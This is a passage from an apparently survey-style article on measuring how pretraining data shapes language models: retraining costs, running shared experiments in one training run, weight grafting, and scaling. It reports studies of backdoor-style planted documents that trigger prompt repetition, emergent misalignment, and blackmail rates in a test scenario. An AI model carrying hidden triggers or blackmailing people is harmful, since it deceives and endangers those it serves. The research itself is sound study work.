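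Removing more and more of the examples that the language model had linked to presenting both sides made that behaviour less common, but removing random examples as a control reduced it just as much.

The methods did work when the source of a behaviour was known. Rosser and Lee mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which make a model misbehave more generally, with 6,000 harmless ones. A model trained on the mixture gave misaligned answers 18.7 percent of the time. Retraining without the 6,000 examples that the language model scored highest reduced this to zero. The rate was 2.7 percent with the probe, 6.1 percent with the comparison of activations, 12.2 percent with EK-FAC and 13.9 percent with random removal. EK-FAC had removed slightly more of the harmful examples than the comparison of activations did, so, as with the 50 facts, the number of relevant examples removed did not determine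 the effect.

Rosser and Lee suspect that most of the habits were already present after mid-training, and that almost any fine-tuning on conversations brings them out. Training only on coding problems did produce most of them, but not refusal. Refusal returned when they added back the examples that the probe or the language model had linked to it. Filtering worked somewhat better when they started from a checkpoint before mid-training, especially for the remark about feelings.

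In the comments, one reader objected that the title was misleading, and the team agreed that the work isn't relevant to pretraining. Another pointed out that the starting model had already been trained on text much like the fine-tuning data during OLMo's mid-training. The team agreed and cited their runs from the earlier checkpoint.

A third reader challenged Rosser and Lee's finding that stripping the bold markers from the training data did not make the model use bold less often. In the reader's quick replication, removing the markers from the right data did reduce the use of bold. The starting model also used bold in 69 percent of answers, rather than the 29 percent originally found, so fine-tuning would account for much less of the bold text. The reader cautioned that the replication used different questions and might contain mistakes.

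### Whether retraining is a clean standard

Retraining measures the effect that an influence function estimates, but the result varies randomly from run to run. Yu and colleagues removed over 11,000 examples and averaged over eight seeds, and their standard errors were still 2 to 4 points. Such a test would not detect the effect of a single example. If an influence estimate doesn't match the result of a single run, the estimate may be wrong or the run may be unusual.

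Even without noise, the effects of single documents don't add up to the effect of a group. Suppose that two documents state a fact, and the model gives the right answer a probability of 0.8 if it trains on at least one of them and 0.1 if it trains on neither. Removing either document alone changes nothing, so each has an influence of zero, but removing both lowers the probability by 0.7. If the model instead needs both documents to learn the fact, removing either one lowers the probability by 0.7, and adding the two effects gives 1.4, twice the true effect of removing both. A method could estimate every individual effect perfectly and still choose a poor set of documents to remove.

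A removal test is a good way to measure how this kind of model changes without a particular set of documents, but it can't confirm the influence score of any single document in the set. Training hundreds of models on random parts of the corpus, as Zhang and colleagues did, comes closer to checking individual scores.

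## What the experiments cost and how researchers economise

Researchers can afford to train hundreds of models only if each one is small, and many can't afford even a second run of a larger model. They have several ways to economise, but each limits what they can conclude from the experiment.

### The cost of a run

A common rule estimates how much arithmetic a training run takes:

operations ≈ 6 × weights × training tokens

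Predicting a token takes about two operations per weight, one multiplication and one addition. Calculating the gradients takes about four more.

Speck and Shepard trained models with 124 million weights on 2.5 billion tokens, so each run took about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations and all 32 runs took about 6 × 10¹⁹. A single run of the largest size in Hubble, with 8 billion weights and 500 billion tokens, takes about 2.4 × 10²² operations, or 400 times as many as all 32 small runs.

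The table compares the rule with the computing times that three teams reported. The A100 and H100 are two generations of Nvidia processor.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speck and Shepard | 124 million | 2.5 billion | 1.9 × 10¹⁸ | 9.8 hours |
| Wei and colleagues, small model | 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 7.2 × 10²⁰ | 1,130 A100 hours |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk | 1.5 billion | 210 billion | 1.9 × 10²¹ | 2,880 H100 hours |
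| Wei and colleagues, large model | 8.3 billion | 100 billion | 5.0 × 10²¹ | 7,620 A100 hours |

The two Hubble runs fit the rule well. The large model had 6.9 times as many weights as the small one and took 6.7 times as long to train. At the same speed, training the large model on 500 billion tokens would take about 38,000 A100 hours, or 25 days on the 64 processors the team used.

An experiment needs a separate training run for each combination of condition and seed. Comparing three doses of a text with an untreated twin, using five seeds for each, requires 20 runs. With Speck and Shepard's small model, these would take about eight days on one machine. With the 8-billion-weight model and 500 billion tokens, they would take about 760,000 A100 hours, or 16 months on 64 A100s.

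Trial runs also use compute. Wei and colleagues used about 200,000 A100 hours in total, but the 21 models they describe would need only about 126,000 at the speeds above. Preliminary experiments and slower early setups probably used much of the rest.

A few teams have nevertheless trained models with about 7 billion weights or more on hundreds of billions of tokens. Hubble's largest models have 8 billion weights, and those in *Deep Ignorance* and *Alignment Pretraining* have 6.9 billion, all with one run per condition at these sizes. Souly and colleagues' poisoning experiments used models with up to 13 billion. These models are still small by commercial standards. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate that the largest pretraining runs took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 20,000 times as many as Hubble's largest run.

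### Retraining less

Retraining briefly from a checkpoint takes the least compute. OLMo 2 1B processes about 2.1 million tokens per step, so the 500-step runs by Nadkarni and colleagues used about a billion tokens each, roughly one four-thousandth of the model's main training stage.

A short run needs a fairly large change to the data to produce a measurable effect. When Bordt and Pawelczyk trained a checkpoint for 100 steps, changing 0.001 percent of the tokens generally made no measurable difference, while changing 0.1 percent raised accuracy on the simplest reasoning problems by 20 percentage points. They also warn that changing too many tokens at once can make training unstable because of the sudden shift in the text.

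Short runs are also better suited to adding text than to removing it. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that removing memorised passages for 100 steps did not significantly affect whether the model could recite them, since it had already trained on them. Nadkarni and colleagues avoided this problem by targeting facts that the model had not yet learned at the start of each stretch of training.

Researchers can also use a developer's released run as the twin, which saves up to half the training. Bordt and Pawelczyk gave their model the same design, initial weights and data order as OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute had planned its run for 4 trillion tokens, so the learning rate was still high after 210 billion. Bordt and Pawelczyk therefore followed the official schedule for 90,000 steps, then lowered the learning rate to zero over the last 10,000. To make the twin, they took the official checkpoint from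 step 90,000 and lowered its learning rate in the same way, training on unaltered text. The twin therefore needed only a tenth of a run's training.

In return, they had to accept the Allen Institute's choices of model size, corpus and schedule. They also trained models with 179 million, 546 million and 2.7 billion weights, sizes at which the OLMo 2 family has no official runs. A single official run can't show how much the results would vary between seeds, and it may differ from the treated run in hardware and software, as it did for Banaei and colleagues.

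Rerunning only mid-training for OLMo 2 1B takes 50 billion tokens instead of 4 trillion, one eightieth as many. According to *Signal and Noise* (2025), developers also use mid-training runs on samples of candidate datasets to estimate how well a model would do if trained on that data from scratch. But these runs can miss effects that depend on seeing the data earlier. In Minder and colleagues' experiment, comments about values changed the model's own values only if they appeared from the start of training.

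Researchers can also randomise many insertions within one run, as in Hubble. Averaging over many texts instead of many runs gives a precise average effect for a kind of text, but doesn't measure variation between runs. Bordt and Pawelczyk extended the idea by combining many unrelated experiments in one run.

### Ten experiments in one run

Bordt and Pawelczyk reasoned that because a model learns many tasks at once during pretraining, researchers should be able to run several experiments in the same training run without them affecting each other. They combined ten experiments in one run, changing 3.7 billion of the 210 billion training tokens, or 1.8 percent. The run took 15 days on eight H100 processors.

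Six of the ten experiments tested invented facts, benchmark questions, canaries, noise added to the input, replaced batches and memorised passages. In a seventh, synthetic school mathematics problems made up 0.09 percent of the training data. The model got much better at such problems, including some that needed slightly more steps than any in its training data. In an eighth, planted documents taught the model to repeat a user's prompt whenever the prompt contained a certain string.

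The last two experiments provide material for later research, and Bordt and Pawelczyk report no results from them. One inserted news articles in varying numbers of copies, for studies of how to make models forget. The other inserted 1.5 billion tokens of ordinary text. A separate group designed it without knowing the details of the other experiments, as a first test of whether research groups could share a training run.

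The changes hardly affected the model's overall performance. Its loss on unused text was 2.6100 nats, compared with 2.6088 for the twin, and its accuracy on 10,000 held-out benchmark questions was 55.15 percent, compared with 55.51 percent for the twin.

The main risk is that one experiment changes the result of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call a set of experiments independent if each one's outcome has the same distribution whether it runs alone or alongside any of the others. Checking this directly would require a run for every combination, and ten experiments have 1,024 combinations. They approximate it with a method called continual pretraining dependence testing:

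1. Train a checkpoint for 100 steps on ordinary text, with about 1 percent replaced by the data from one experiment.
2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, and subtract their values without any inserted data.
3. Repeat this for each experiment, then once more with the data from all of them together.

Suppose the mathematics problems alone raise mathematics accuracy by 20 points, and the canaries alone don't change it. If all the data together also raises accuracy by 20 points, there is no sign of interference. If accuracy rises by only 12 points, some of the other data has probably made the problems harder to learn.

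To check that the method could detect dependence, they applied it to ten benchmarks with overlapping content. Training on the answers to one set of science questions raised accuracy on a harder set by 6.2 points, and many other pairs of benchmarks also affected each other. They found no significant effects of their own experiments on one another, and the result was the same with a much later checkpoint and with models of 7 and 13 billion weights.

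The test could not include the experiment on memorised passages, which depends on keeping text out of the entire run. It could also miss some interactions. Training on canaries alone can't show whether canaries slow the learning of invented facts, because that short run contains no invented facts. The combined run tests this, but opposite effects from different experiments could cancel out. An interaction that builds up over 100,000 steps also might not appear within 100 steps.

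The five experiments that repeated earlier studies also reached the same broad conclusions as the originals. Sharing a run therefore seems safe for small, unrelated changes. Bordt and Pawelczyk caution against combining experiments that target similar behaviour or alter a large part of the corpus. Removing 30 percent of the text, as Kandpal and colleagues did, for example, would change the conditions for every other experiment in the run.

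### Adding a belief to a finished model

Developers usually want to know how a change to the pretraining documents will affect the finished assistant, so they have to repeat post-training after each change. A common shortcut is to train the finished assistant directly on the new documents, but this can damage what it learned in post-training.

Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose a cheaper substitute called grafting. They train the base model, the version before post-training, on documents that portray something as true. They then add the resulting change in its weights to the finished assistant:

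grafted weights = assistant's weights + (base weights after the documents − base weights before)

This would match real mid-training if post-training changed the weights in the same way with or without the documents. To test how closely it matches, the team ran the full procedure on Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion weights. They trained its base version on ordinary web text mixed with documents meant to give it an unusual concern for animal welfare, then post-trained it on 200,000 examples. For the control, they replaced the documents with web text of the same length.

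For the graft, the researchers added the difference between the two base models to the finished control. This excludes the effect of extra training on web text. For the shortcut, they trained the finished control on the documents. The table gives averages over two seeds. Consistency, scored from 0 to 100, measures how strongly the model prefers one item to another across a set of 500.

| Model | Animal-welfare behaviour (0–100) | School mathematics (%) | Consistency of preferences |
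|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 29 | 82 | 18 |
| Real mid-training | 46 | 92 | 16 |
| Graft | 72 | 65 | 14 |
| Finished model trained directly | 66 | 3 | 11 |

Grafting did far less damage than direct training, but it greatly exaggerated the behaviour. Real mid-training raised the behaviour score by 17 points, grafting by 43 and direct training by 37, so direct training, the older shortcut, was slightly closer to the real result on this measure. The grafted model was also too ready to treat invented companies and drugs as real, even ones unrelated to the documents. In this respect, grafting still did about two-thirds as much damage as direct training, while real mid-training did almost none.

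Grafting also overstated the effect of mid-training in a larger test. The test used a 120-billion-weight model that another team had mid-trained on documents about good values and released along with a control. In a scenario that gives the model an opportunity to blackmail someone, the mid-trained model did so in 31.5 percent of trials after fine-tuning, compared with 37 percent for the control and only 1.2 percent for the grafted model. After reinforcement learning, the last stage of post-training, the figures for the mid-trained, control and grafted models were 32.5, 45 and 0.2 percent respectively.

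Nutter and colleagues explain that post-training removed much of the documents' effect, but the graft avoided this because they added it afterwards. They recommend grafting to find the direction of an effect before changing the real training data. Using it to predict the blackmail rate would have given a far too optimistic result. Grafting may even get the direction wrong if post-training reverses an effect, as may have happened with Tice and colleagues' model with added bad examples.

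Grafting makes experiments possible on much larger models than most teams could pretrain. Nutter and colleagues used it on models with up to 284 billion weights. For a 32-billion-weight version of OLMo 3, they trained one set of add-on weights before post-training and reused it at every later stage. Add-on weights trained at later stages did much more damage.

### Whether small-model results hold for larger models

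Researchers can't run all their experiments on small models, because the effect of a data change can depend on model size. In Bordt and Pawelczyk's runs, the planted documents worked even in the 179-million-weight model, but contaminated benchmark questions had larger effects in larger models. The mathematics problems produced reasoning ability only in models with at least 546 million weights. In their short test runs, the same problems raised accuracy by 45.4 points in the 1B model but only 7.6 in the 13B, because the larger models could already solve most of the problems. An effect can therefore appear only above a certain model size and then shrink in still larger models.

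*Small-to-Large Generalization* (Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry, 2025) found closer agreement between small and large models when comparing whole datasets. The team trained models with 40 million to 760 million weights on ten datasets and measured their loss on six tests. Datasets that gave the 57-million-weight model a lower loss generally also gave the largest model a lower loss. Training the 57-million-weight model took 175 times less computation than training the largest, because it was smaller and was trained on proportionally less text.

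Agreement was much worse for the 40-million-weight model on two question-answering tests, one of them TriviaQA, which Kandpal and colleagues used to study factual knowledge. But small models could be informative even about tasks they couldn't do. On two tests of common sense, some answered no better than chance, yet their losses still tracked those of the largest model, which is a good reason to measure log-probabilities as well as accuracy. The agreement may not extend to small edits, however, because the ten datasets differed from each other far more than the training data of a treated run and its twin usually do.

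Training settings can also change the result. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?*, compared a web corpus with a more strictly deduplicated version of it. Their 125-million-weight model did better when trained on the original corpus at one ordinary learning rate, but better when trained on the deduplicated version at a slightly higher rate.

They explain such reversals with an approximation for a single training step. If η is the learning rate, a measures how well the training gradient aligns with the test gradient, and c measures the curvature of the test loss in the direction of the step:

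change in test loss ≈ −η × a + η² × c ÷ 2

Suppose dataset A has a = 1 and c = 10, while dataset B has a = 0.8 and c = 2. At a learning rate of 0.01, A lowers the loss by 0.0095 and B by 0.0079. At 0.1, A lowers it by 0.05 and B by 0.07, so B is now better.

The team then ranked 23 datasets with the small model and compared the ranking with that of a 1-billion-weight model whose settings they had tuned for each dataset. The rankings often disagreed when the small model used a standard learning rate of 0.0003. At 0.00001, the rank correlation rose above 0.95. Such a low rate may work well for choosing a dataset, but it would not suit studies of forgetting, because forgetting depends on the learning rate. The finding also complicates the usual practice of giving treated and untreated runs identical settings, since the result of a large change, such as deduplicating the corpus, may hold only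 for the settings used. But an edit to a single passage should hardly affect which settings are best.

Mohri and colleagues found a reversal that depends on size. They drew random samples of unfiltered web text, applied five standard quality filters, and trained models with 15 million to 7 billion weights on the resulting datasets. They allowed many passes over the same text to find out how good a model each dataset could produce with unlimited computing.

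On a sample of 670 million tokens, the smallest model did worse with unfiltered text than with four of the five filtered versions, however long it trained. Models with 330 million weights or more eventually did better with unfiltered text than with any filtered version. A team that tested only the smallest model would have reached the opposite conclusion about filtering.

One reason may be that the filters left very little text. The strictest kept 2.1 percent, or about 14 million tokens, which the models had to train on many times. But larger models seem able to learn from very poor text. When the team added web documents with their words in random order, the 15-million-weight model got worse, while the 330-million-weight model eventually got better in all but the most extreme mixture. Mohri and colleagues point out that shuffling a sentence about the capital of France still leaves "France"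 and "Paris" together. They expect false statements to remain harmful at any model size.

The larger the sample, the longer models trained on unfiltered text took to overtake those trained on filtered text. A model with 1 billion weights needed about one pass over the 670-million-token sample, but ten passes over a sample of 10 billion tokens. Mohri and colleagues project that for a full web corpus of 240 trillion tokens, unfiltered text would overtake one of the standard filters at around 10³⁰ operations. That is about 2,000 times the estimated compute of the largest existing runs, and the projection extrapolates from samples 24,000 times smaller than the corpus. The evidence that the reversal happens is much stronger than the evidence for when it would happen in practice.

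The result applies to quality filters and doesn't imply that subject filters would stop working. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, removing medical text had a larger effect in larger models.

Researchers can look for such trends fairly cheaply by training models of several sizes. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, a model half the size needs a quarter of the compute. Adding models at a half, a quarter and an eighth of the largest size therefore raises the total compute by only about a third. The three extra sizes can show whether an effect is growing, shrinking or close to reversing, although the trend may still change in larger models.
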